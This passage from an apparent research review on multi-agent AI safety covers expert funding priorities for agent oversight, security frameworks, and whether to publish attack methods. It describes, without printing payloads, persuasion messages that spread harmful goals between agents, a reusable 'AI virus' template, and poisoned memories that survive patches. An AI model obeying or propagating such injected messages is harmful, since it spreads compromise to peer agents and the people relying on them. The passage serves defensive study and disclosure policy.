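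O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to rate 105 research areas by importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Oversight and monitoring of agents scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for progress, and research on interactions between agents also ranked highly. The report recommends funding test environments for groups of agents within two years. Its ratings are only a rough guide, because nine people rated the oversight of agents and the area ranked first overall had three or four ratings. The experts answered between December 2024 and early March 2025, when there was much less evidence about large groups of agents.

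*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 sets of security guidance with a list of 193 threats to groups of agents. It gave each set up to three points for its coverage of each threat. OWASP's guidance for agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Unpredictable behaviour was the worst-covered category of threat, averaging 1.23 points, followed by data leakage at 1.34.

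The paper also says that no framework covers the majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with a top score of 65.3%. The percentage may be the average score divided by three. If so, 65.3% means 1.96 points, just under the 2 that the paper treats as an acceptable minimum. A framework that ignored every threat could then still score 33% if the lowest mark is one point. The threat list is another weakness, because an AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates and the paper describes an initial review by one certified professional. Above all, the scores measure what the guidance mentions, so they can't show that following it makes anyone safer.

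All these agendas support studying agents in context instead of judging a model by its answers alone. They offer less guidance on how much evidence is enough. For example, they identify poisoned memory as a problem but don't specify what survival time or reproduction number would make a product unfit for release.

By late 2026, some of the work was under way. A Singaporean research fund and Alibaba support the study by Zheng and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues work at a laboratory run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its risk report. The Cooperative AI Foundation is looking for proposals but doesn't say how much funding it will provide. It gives priority to work that wouldn't happen without its support, so projects with commercial value are unlikely to qualify. It could therefore fund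 studies that companies have little reason to pay for, such as those that repeat expensive runs or follow agents for months.

### Whether better tests of single agents would be enough

Experiments with 1,000 agents are worthwhile only if cheaper tests would miss something important. Arguably, better tests of single agents would catch most of the problem. A message can spread by persuasion only if each agent accepts it, and a tester can measure acceptance with one agent and a realistic message. Wu and colleagues did this without running a group and found harm rates of up to 95%. If developers trained their agents to resist such messages, the reproduction number would fall in every group that used those agents. Memory tests can also begin with one agent, and a developer can fix any flaw they find before anyone builds a swarm.

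Agents in the same experiment did almost no harm on normal tasks, which shows why ordinary single-agent tests are inadequate. A tester has to know which situations to test. For the July attack, the tester would have had to anticipate a message board, a coordinator and hundreds of peers with working credentials. Testing one agent also doesn't reveal how many contacts it will have, how long operators will take to clean it or whether an attacker has divided a harmful job among several agents.

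A sensible approach would be to test single agents often, using memories and messages taken from real groups of agents, and use the results to predict what a group will do. Researchers could then check the predictions with a few full-size runs. If the predictions repeatedly match the results, large experiments could become less frequent. So far, too few full-size runs have been repeated to tell whether the predictions would match.

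### Publishing attack methods

Other researchers need the details of an attack to check its reported success rate, and developers need them to fix the weakness it exploits. Defences that look strong against old attacks often fail when someone adapts the attack, so testers need current examples. Wu and colleagues published their code and test inputs so that others could reuse them in this work.

The danger of publishing an attack depends on how much work it saves other attackers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a message made for one model often fails on another, so it is less useful to someone who copies it. The template in *Share-Borne AI Virus* is more worrying because the researchers designed it to carry any harmful goal without being rewritten, although they still had to adapt it to each model. The usual practice of publishing after a fix is less safe for attacks on learning agents,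 because a software update may close the weakness but leave the poisoned memories in place.

Researchers can give operators enough information to judge the risk without publishing a working attack, by reporting the channel, the access required, the success rate, the controls and the result of every run. Others can use harmless tracers to repeat the measurements of spread. Researchers could share the working messages with only the affected developers and a few vetted laboratories. This would slow independent checks and give those laboratories considerable power over which findings count as established. It also depends on the recipients keeping the messages secret, and the attempts on METR's systems suggest that they can't take this for granted.
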